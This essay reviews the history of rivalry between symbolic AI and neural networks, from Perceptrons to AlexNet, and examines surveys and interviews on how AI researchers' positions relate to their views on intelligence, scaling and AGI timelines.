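Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review. He thought they had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, since nobody who worked on perceptrons regarded the single-layer version as typical. He also objected to their choice of problems, arguing that a model of human perception shouldn't have to tell whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, because people can't see that either. Minsky and Papert had compared the perceptron with an ordinary computer program, which can count dots easily, so each side was using a standard that favored its own approach.

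### How the book came to close the field

Neural-network research was already in trouble when *Perceptrons* came out, although AI researchers widely took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved to signal processing, where its learning methods worked well for antennas and telephone systems. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, money for the Minos neural-network project ran out in 1966.

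Charles Rosen, who worked on Minos, told Olazaran that he gathered 15 to 25 colleagues, who met for three or four months to choose a project that would get them "into the main fields of artificial intelligence". They decided to build a mobile robot, which became Shakey. He said it took them another year and a half to two years to sell the idea to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

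Rosenblatt stayed with neural networks but couldn't raise enough money for the large machines he wanted. The Office of Naval Research, his main supporter, typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks, reports that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research from 1964 to 1974. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

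Minsky and Papert did want to affect funding. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind their research, and that they were partly motivated by seeing money and effort go into misleading uses of neural networks. But the officials had their own doubts. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. His colleague Marvin Denicoff said that Rosenblatt wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Government agencies increasingly wanted practical benefits from the research they funded from the mid-1960s onward.

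*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) revisits how people came to treat a result about one kind of neural network as a judgment on all of them. It attributes the official version of the story to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and way of distributing money.

The evidence supports him on the timing and on how far readers went beyond the proofs. It also changes how one should read Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's argument, in their 1975 lecture, that the lack of a specific rival theory counted in favour of symbolic AI. By then the researchers most likely to develop one had lost their funding or moved to other work.

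But Olazaran also holds that the winning side's technical superiority can't explain why a controversy ended, because it is a result of how the controversy ended. This goes too far, since no amount of support would have let a single-layer perceptron compute exclusive-or, and more money for Rosenblatt would not necessarily have produced a training method. Many of Olazaran's interviews date from around 1989, when neural networks had become respectable again. By then the networks' supporters had reason to remember persecution, and Minsky and Papert had reason to play down what they had done. Papert admitted in *One AI or Many?* that he was not a neutral observer, since the usual history gave him a part in a fairy tale.

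### The return, and a second exile

A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a meeting in California that led to a new research group. In 1986 its members published two volumes titled *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They chose that name because "connectionism", the usual term for the approach, had a bad reputation.

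That year David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams also published the best-known account of backpropagation, a method for training networks with hidden layers. The old units switched abruptly from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a connection usually had no effect on the output and didn't show which way to adjust the connection. Backpropagation uses units whose output changes smoothly. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much each connection contributed. Networks trained this way could learn exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert's guess about larger networks was wrong, but this took 17 years to become widely known. Others had found versions of the method earlier, including Paul Werbos in 1974.

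By 1989 LeCun was using backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. But from about 1995 to 2007 neural networks fell out of favour again, this time with other machine-learning researchers. Most of them preferred support-vector machines, which draw the widest possible boundary between two classes of examples and worked very well on small datasets.

The argument was largely about convexity. Training searches for the lowest point on a surface that represents error. If the surface is convex, like a single bowl, going downhill always leads to the bottom. A support-vector machine's surface has this shape, but a neural network's has many hollows, and training can end in one where the error is still high. One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers rejected paper after paper, saying "they're not convex!" In 2007 the organisers of the field's main conference turned down a workshop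 on deep networks. LeCun, Hinton and their allies held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

This rejection had practical reasons behind it as well as prejudice. A computer vision researcher recalled that only about five laboratories in the world knew how to get the networks to work. A reviewer in 2000 had good reason to prefer a method that came with a guarantee and gave equal or better results.

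### What the citations show

Cardon and colleagues also looked for the rivalry in publication records. They searched the Web of Science database for terms typical of each approach, such as "expert system" or "perceptron", and found 65,522 publications on symbolic AI and 106,278 on neural networks. They then compared how much work in each group other researchers cited between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the overall growth of science. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again from the mid-1990s.

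They mapped which of the 100 most-cited authors appeared together in the reference lists of a separate set of 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence. The map split into two clusters, one with Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon and the other with Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart.

The citation curve shows neural networks taking the lead just when their supporters, in interviews, say nobody would publish them. The search terms probably explain this conflict. They included "artificial neural network", a common tool in engineering by the 1990s, so a chemist's paper that used one to predict boiling points would count. Neither list included support-vector machines, the main rival by then. The curve therefore tracks the decline of symbolic AI fairly well, but it is a poor measure of prestige within machine learning.

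### The 2012 image contest

The reversal came in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs started by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million examples. Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky entered AlexNet, which he had built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

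Cardon and colleagues' article opens with one interviewee's account of the announcement. He remembered the leading figures in computer vision raising objections to a winner who didn't understand their questions. He also remembered Li asking LeCun whether the models really differed from those LeCun had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answering that they were "exactly the same". His account is best taken as an impression, since he gave error rates slightly different from the published ones and described Krizhevsky, a graduate student, as about 17.

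LeCun's answer was an exaggeration, because AlexNet used several newer techniques. But it differed from the networks of the 1990s mainly in having more data and faster chips, so its success doesn't show that the critics had been wrong about those earlier networks.

The contest was persuasive because computer vision researchers had already accepted it as a fair test. They had competed in it for two years and been proud of much smaller gains. In the perceptron dispute, Block could dismiss parity as a problem that no model of human vision needed to solve, but nobody in computer vision could dismiss recognising photographs that way.

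The winners then became dismissive too. Noema's *Oceania had always been at war with Eastasia* describes a 2015 talk, "Aetherial Symbols", in which Hinton compared belief in symbols to one of the greatest mistakes in the history of science.

### Two accounts from inside AI laboratories

Publications and grants don't show how researchers become committed to an approach through their daily work. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist whose essays appear in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), spent years from the mid-1980s in American laboratories that built expert systems. The builders talked about "extracting" or "acquiring" knowledge from experts, as if it already existed in a consistent form in an expert's head and only needed moving into the machine. They usually interviewed experts in an office and seldom watched them at work. When the interviews went badly, they tended to blame the expert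 or the slow process of extraction.

Forsythe's training as an anthropologist had taught her to assume that people know much that they can't put into words, and that what they say they do differs from what they do. She also noticed this gap when the builders described their own jobs. They regarded writing code as their real work and hardly counted the meetings, correspondence and looking after colleagues that took up much of their day. In one project to explain migraine to patients, she found that the designers had assumed patients wanted to know what neurologists wanted to tell them.

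Forsythe's work helps explain why people expected hand-entered knowledge to be enough. If knowledge is a stock of statements, a forecaster can estimate how long it will take to enter by dividing the number of statements by the rate of entry, as Douglas Lenat did. But Forsythe studied only a few laboratories, and she couldn't show whether training had produced the builders' view or the work had attracted people who already held it.

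Philip Agre described his own training in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997). As a doctoral student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, he learned to read any text as a possible specification for a program. Philosophy and anthropology therefore seemed vague to him, and it took him years to learn to read them differently.

Agre came to doubt that people get through the day by making plans and carrying them out. In 1987 he and David Chapman published Pengi, a program that played a video game without making plans. It also had no permanent names for the objects in the game. It kept track of "the bee I am chasing", whichever bee that was at the moment, rather than "bee 34".

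Many colleagues accepted the program but treated it as a new kind of planning. Agre thought this was because AI researchers used words such as "planning" in both a precise technical sense and a loose everyday one. The loose sense covered almost any sensible behaviour, so they could describe an alternative to planning as another version of it. He also found that they dismissed objections from outside the field unless the critic could say what to build instead, much as Newell and Simon had answered philosophical critics such as Hubert Dreyfus.

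Agre later left AI to work on the social side of computing. His account is the memoir of a reformer who felt he had failed. But AI was not closed to him, since MIT gave him a doctorate and a leading AI conference published the paper on Pengi.

### Four mechanisms of commitment

These cases support four separate explanations of how researchers become committed to an approach. The evidence for each has a weakness:

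| Mechanism | Best evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training decides which problems look central | Agre's account of how he learned to read, and Forsythe's of how builders thought about knowledge | One memoir and a few laboratories. People may choose a field because they already share its view |
| Funding rewards a programme | The move from Minos to Shakey, and Rosenblatt's failure to raise large sums | Officials also had technical reasons for doubt |
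| Skills lose value when a method wins | Computer vision after 2012, when networks learned the features that specialists had designed by hand | Cardon and colleagues relied on three interviews, all with people who took part in the revival |
| Communities choose the tests | Parity in 1969 and convexity around 2000 | The same community can choose a test that proves it wrong, as with ImageNet |

Minsky unintentionally gave another example of the first mechanism. He said in 1981 that *Perceptrons* had been "too good", because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do. A field without problems of a suitable size for students has trouble training its next generation, even if nobody is hostile to it.

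The third mechanism gives researchers a personal reason to resist. One interviewee said that the 2012 result had more or less thrown out ten years of intelligence and fine-tuning. Computer vision specialists had spent those years learning to design features by hand. The new method instead required them to choose the number of layers, the connections and the training settings, largely by trial and error. An experienced researcher who read the new papers said he was "too old for this". Such a researcher may see weaknesses in the new method that its supporters miss, but also has a lot to lose by admitting that it works.

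Funding can change what researchers work on without changing what they believe. Widrow left neural networks, but he never accepted that *Perceptrons* had refuted them. He told Olazaran that the things Minsky and Papert had proved impossible were "pretty much irrelevant", because his group already worked with more complex networks. Judging opinion in 1970 by the number of active projects would have overestimated how many people thought neural networks were hopeless. Forecasters could make the same mistake today if they treat the popularity of language models as a measure of expert agreement, since some researchers may work on them because that is where the money and computers are.

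### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The history of AI is a single case, so it can't show how the field would have developed with different leaders. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared many cases in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

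"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died while still active in research. It compares the small fields in which those 452 had worked with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about a fifth, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

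Few of the scientists could have blocked rivals directly by editing journals or awarding grants. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Newcomers were also rarer in fields where the dead scientist's collaborators were closely connected or controlled funding and journals.

This study gives much better evidence that established leaders can discourage new ideas than any single history does. It supports a fifth mechanism, deference to a leading figure, more directly than it supports the four in the table. But the effect is modest and may not apply to AI. The study covered narrow topics in biology, while symbolic AI and neural networks were whole approaches spread over many universities. Leading AI research now also depends on computers that only a few companies can afford, so the death or retirement of one scientist would not by itself make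 it easier for outsiders to enter.

The dates don't fit Planck's remark well either. Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Minsky were all alive when neural networks returned in 1986, and Minsky lived until 2016, four years after AlexNet. Rosenblatt, the one leader who died early, was on the losing side. No wave of newcomers entered his field after his death, probably because it had little money left to attract them.

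### People who changed their minds

Some researchers have abandoned views they had built their reputations on. Minsky built a neural-network machine in 1951, before he turned to symbolic AI. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, and Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. Both later became critics of symbolic AI.

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind is a striking recent example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue later proved him wrong. He spent decades writing programs that made analogies, which he considered central to thought, and he expected machines to remain far below people for a long time. In June 2022 he published GPT-3's absurd answers to absurd questions and concluded that it had no idea what it was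 talking about. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon leave humanity far behind. He still disliked much of what language models wrote, and in July 2023 he criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

Hinton changed his mind too, but about when machines would become more intelligent than people. He had long thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. When he left Google in May 2023 he said he no longer believed this, and he soon suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had expected to improve neural networks by making them more like brains. He now suspected that backpropagation was already a better way of learning than the brain's, because language models stored far more knowledge than any person, in far fewer connections. Identical copies of a model could also share what they learned much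 faster than people can.

Hofstadter's case is better evidence than Hinton's that results can change a committed researcher's mind, because his new view made much of his own work look less important. Hinton's new forecast was alarming, and he gave up a job to speak about it, but it also implied that the method he had championed for decades was even more powerful than he had thought. Neither case shows how common such changes are, because famous people make the news when they announce a change of mind, not when they quietly keep the same opinion.

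## What surveys and interviews show about position and belief

Two famous researchers, Hofstadter and Hinton, announced that they had changed their minds. Finding out whether a researcher's job usually goes with a particular view of AI requires asking many less famous people the same questions. Several groups have done this since 2012, mostly by survey.

### The same criteria, different verdicts

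Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). The 303 who finished the questionnaire came from fields such as machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, and most worked at universities in Europe or North America. They saw ten possible criteria of intelligence, each with a one-line definition, and ticked those that mattered to them. Then they ticked the ones they thought current language models lacked.

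| Criterion | Matters for intelligence | Missing from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar problems | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

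Researchers in different sectors, career stages and fields chose nearly the same criteria for intelligence. Højer and colleagues compared the groups on ten criteria, making 30 comparisons in all, and found only two significant differences. Few postdocs chose having a body, and few students chose interacting with an environment. Chance alone would produce one or two such results.

The respondents disagreed much more about whether current systems are intelligent. 29% agreed that systems based on language models were intelligent. In a separate question about animals and machines, more people called ants intelligent than called these chatbots intelligent, and fewer called amoebas intelligent. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed that current systems were intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed.

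Højer and colleagues give no table of how many people were in each subgroup. The percentages can be reconciled with the overall 29%, but if everyone else was as doubtful as the seniors, then students and postdocs made up only about a fifth of the sample, and each percentage rests on perhaps 30 people.

About 40% of respondents agreed that later systems based on similar technology would be intelligent, and the survey found no significant difference between juniors and seniors on this question. That doesn't prove that they agree, but it does make their disagreement about today's systems weak evidence that their forecasts differ.

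Researchers' answers to both questions varied with their goals. Only 16.2% said they aimed to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely to consider current systems intelligent and to expect future ones to be. People who study or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly with both claims. These correlations were modest, at around 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Working in AI is not the same as wanting to build intelligence, since about 73% of those who named AI as their main field did not consider current systems intelligent.

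Researchers seem to differ more in how they apply the concept than in how they define it. One reason may be that they have no agreed way to apply it, as 62% said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. But two people who tick the same criterion may also mean different things by it. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes a survey question on what a process must have to count as reasoning. About 37% required a guarantee that the results are correct, and 24% required a formal system and a program that solves problems within it. Someone who requires a guarantee will say that language models can't reason, while someone who doesn't may disagree, even if both ticked "reasoning" as a criterion of intelligence.

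### Scaling, and what researchers think their colleagues believe

The AAAI survey's better-known result, reported by TechSpot, is that 76% of its 475 respondents thought adding compute and data to current AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in corporate research, so the figure mostly describes opinion at universities. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* cites the report's related finding that only 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly over designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. As in the survey by Højer and colleagues, most of the people who doubted the technology were not trying to build general intelligence.

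The 76% is also hard to interpret because "current" approaches keep changing. Models are now trained on problems whose answers can be checked, and a respondent could count that as scaling or as the new approach that had been missing.

Survey results on symbolic methods may depend on who answers. AAAI reports that 62% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But only slightly over 55% of the sample, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of them said the topic was relevant to their own research. Researchers who work on reasoning may know the subject best, but they also have the most reason to want their methods to matter.

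Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 327 active authors in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle language. In the early summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the respondents said whether they agreed with controversial statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

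| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |

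Survey respondents thought belief in scaling was nearly three times as common as it was. Michael and colleagues suggest that social media may amplify extreme views, or that people who aren't sure guess near 50%. The survey's statement about scaling was also extreme, and someone who rejected it could still have expected a great deal from scaling. Even so, the result suggests that a field's loudest debates can be a poor guide to what its members believe.

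In the same survey, people in industry were less likely to say that private firms have too much influence. This was the strongest link between any demographic group and any answer, with a correlation of −0.25. Working in industry therefore accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in answers to that question (the square of the correlation), and less for the others.

Opinions were more closely linked to one another. Authors who thought a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and less likely to think explicit linguistic structure necessary (−0.38). One would expect this if people's views of AI follow from a conception of intelligence, regardless of who employs them. But these links are moderate at best, and the main division, for and against large models, explained only about 12% of the variation in the answers.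 Michael and colleagues add that some answers may signal which camp a person identifies with rather than what they believe.

### Interviews inside and outside the companies

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report a sharper divide. They invited 182 researchers to discuss whether AI will come to do AI research, and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

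Most of the researchers expected AI to speed up programming first, then take over parts of a research project, and eventually run whole projects. They disagreed about how AI would reach the last stage. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while more of the academics expected large obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. This is close to the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky over how many ideas are missing, with the academics nearer to the few-insights view.

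The divide had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which the professor described as largely a huge search through the settings that affect a model's performance. A PhD student doubted that language models could have field-changing ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change a field. But the student expected that within a year or two AI would find much more efficient ways to train models.

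The participants gave several explanations for the difference. A former company researcher attributed it to direct experience, since people inside the companies had watched the systems improve from year to year and remembered earlier objections that "just turned out to be false". Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. The more sceptical participants said that companies that depend on investors gain from making large promises.

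Academics face the opposite pressure. A professor said that people at universities take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. One company researcher thought academics were also afraid of losing funding, whereas managers at the companies encouraged staff to talk about such scenarios. The remarks by the professor and the student carry some extra weight because they described a bias in their own community, whereas the explanation from direct experience is more flattering to the person who gave it.

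This study is better at finding explanations than at measuring how common each view is. Participants were not a random sample. Ten came through personal contacts or recommendations, and seven because they had published on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so the academics had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. One author developed the categories for analysing the interviews. The AI system Claude sorted the participants' views for the charts that compare the groups, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies the study covers.

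The groups were also very small. Suppose that six of the seven company researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. Even if employers made no difference to people's views, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

### Experts, outsiders and a misread spreadsheet

The well-known claim that experts do no better than anyone else at forecasting AI goes back to *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper compared 95 dated predictions, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups' forecasts were indistinguishable.

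Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. The spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. A specialist who gave reasons for a date could therefore be counted as a non-expert.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* lists some of the odd results. Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the formula for universal intelligence, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Shakey for *Life*, counted as an expert. Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In 2014, they and ÓhÉigeartaigh published nearly equal spreads of 26 and 27 years, which probably contain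 the same error because they came from the same database.

Armstrong then compared the groups again, this time by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but they do show a link between position and belief. AGI researchers were twice as likely as AI researchers in general to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. Most of the predicted dates have yet to pass, so this doesn't show whether AGI researchers were better or worse at forecasting.

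In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) found smaller differences. They asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years after that.

| Group | Median date | Median chance of far surpassing people within 30 years |
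|---|---|---|
| Participants at conferences on AGI | 2040 | 90% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 2048 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2050 | 50% |

The groups' median dates were within ten years of each other, although the philosophers tended to be critical of claims of easy progress and the AGI researchers were committed to pursuing general intelligence. Within each group, the standard deviation was more than 100 years, partly because a few people gave extremely late dates. The groups disagreed more about what would happen once such a machine existed. Response rates ranged from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for the AGI conferences, whose participants knew the people running the survey.

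Müller and Bostrom also came close to testing whether people's conceptions of intelligence determine their forecasts. They asked which of 17 options, including neural networks, logic, faster hardware and copying a human brain, would contribute most to human-level AI. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. For example, people who considered a body essential didn't expect human-level AI to take longer.

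This finding counts against any simple link between conceptions of intelligence and forecast dates, but the test was crude. Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked, and two people who both favour neural networks may disagree completely about how much compute the networks need. The finding does fit McCarthy's career, since he kept the same diagnosis for fifty years but changed his forecast.

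The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares experts with superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events of many kinds. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

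Few superforecasters have careers that depend on AI, so the three-year difference suggests that working in the field doesn't by itself change people's forecast dates much. But a single median for all the experts could hide a gap between those at companies and those at universities. The superforecasters may also have based their dates partly on what experts had published, which would mean the two groups' answers are not independent.

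### Four explanations of the gap

Company researchers and academics might differ for any of the reasons that Field and colleagues' participants gave, and for several at once. Each explanation implies something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | What it implies | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Position shapes belief | People's views change after they change jobs | Ask the same people before and after they join or leave a company |
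| Belief selects position | People who later join companies already think differently | Ask doctoral students, then follow them into their careers |
| Insiders know more | Company staff predict near-term results better, and outsiders come round once they can use the same systems | Score dated predictions from both groups, or show outsiders what insiders have seen and ask again |
| Incentives affect what people say | The same person says one thing in public and another in private | Compare public statements with anonymous answers, or pay people for accuracy |

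Following people over time would separate the first two explanations. Suppose that 60% of the students who later join companies expect AI to automate AI research within ten years, compared with 30% of those who stay at universities. Two years later the figures are 75% and 35%, so the gap has grown from 30 points to 40. Selection explains the original 30, and something that happened after the students took their jobs explains the other 10. That could be pressure from colleagues or better information, so researchers would still have to check which group's predictions came true.

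No study described here followed people in this way. Field and colleagues interviewed four former company researchers, whose mixed views fit almost any explanation. Doubters may be more likely to leave, people may become doubtful after leaving, or they may feel freer to express doubts they already had.

The evidence on the other two is somewhat better. Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity and still found a gap, so the gap can't be due only to what companies want the public to hear. But anonymity doesn't remove every incentive. People who spend years defending a position in front of colleagues may come to believe it, in which case the incentive has changed what they think as well as what they say.

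How much weight inside knowledge deserves depends on the kind of forecast. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts judge well and found that quick, clear feedback matters a great deal. Staff at an AI company can predict how well the next model will do and find out within weeks or months whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on forecasts of AGI. Inside knowledge is therefore a good reason to listen to company researchers about the coming year, but a much weaker reason to accept their date for human-level AI.

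Some of the evidence insiders rely on is also public. One company researcher planned on the assumption that METR's time horizons would keep doubling every four months, but METR publishes its figures, so an academic could have made the same forecast. Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to check the evidence that is private. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep for themselves models that can speed up AI research.

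The difference between junior and senior researchers is similarly hard to explain. Senior researchers may doubt that present systems are intelligent because they have seen earlier hopes fail, in which case their doubt would reflect knowledge. They may also doubt it because language models have displaced the methods on which they built their careers. Or students may belong to a generation that learned its trade on language models and will hold the same views at sixty. A single survey can't distinguish the effect of age from the effect of generation, but repeating it over ten or twenty years could.

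The link with research goals is the easiest to explain by selection. Someone who thinks machines can't become intelligent is unlikely to make a career of trying to build intelligent ones. The goal could also influence the belief, since people who work on making a system more intelligent may start to notice signs that they have succeeded.

### Whether a convenient belief is a suspect one

A belief can serve someone's career and still be true, although people on both sides like to attribute their opponents' views to self-interest. For example, a company researcher who expects rapid progress may be right, regardless of what the company's investors want to hear.

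A person's interests affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a clear path to automated AI research exists, and a company researcher says it does. If company researchers would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the probability rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If pressure from colleagues and investors would lead them to say it 80% of the time even when it is false, the probability rises only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

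Learning about the pressure removes most of the reason to believe the researcher, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite. The probability falls back almost to 50%, where it was before the researcher spoke. Lowering it below 50% would require evidence about AI rather than facts about investors.

The same calculation applies to an academic who says there are major obstacles. If fear of ridicule would lead academics to say so 80% of the time when there are none, their scepticism also moves the probability by only about three points. A critic who dismisses the companies' optimism as marketing should therefore be just as ready to dismiss academics' scepticism as fashion. Someone who has spent thirty years on symbolic methods also has an interest in believing that neural networks need them.

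Statements that go against a person's interests deserve more weight. With the same invented numbers, company researchers would report major obstacles 20% of the time when these exist and 10% of the time when they don't. A report of obstacles from one of them would therefore raise the probability that they exist from 50% to 67%. By the same reasoning, the professor who saw no barrier to automating a PhD student's work tells us more than a company researcher who says the same thing, if the pressure on professors favours scepticism.

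A person's interests matter much less when other people can check the argument. Minsky and Papert wanted to stop money going into misleading uses of neural networks, but their theorems about single-layer perceptrons are still valid. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which gains from a proof that demonstrates Claude's abilities, but volunteers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with independent programs. But even the most careful forecasts of when AGI will arrive rely on judgements that nobody can verify yet, such as how much compute is enough, and a person's interests could affect those judgements without anyone noticing.

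Suspicion of motives can also go too far, because almost any statement can be made to look self-serving. A critic can say that employees of an AI company who predict rapid progress are pleasing investors, that those who warn of its dangers are advertising how powerful their product is, and that those who expect slow progress are trying to avoid regulation. Because this kind of explanation fits every possible statement, it gives no reason to doubt any particular one.

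Armstrong and Sotala tested one popular explanation of this kind, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the explanation. The misread column does not affect this test, which used the forecasters' ages.

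The number of people who hold a view can mislead for a related reason. Field et al.'s participants generally said that their colleagues held similar views. If people in the same laboratory share evidence, arguments and bosses, a hundred of them who agree have not made a hundred independent judgements. This applies both to a company where nearly everyone expects an automated AI researcher and to the 76% of AAAI's respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough.
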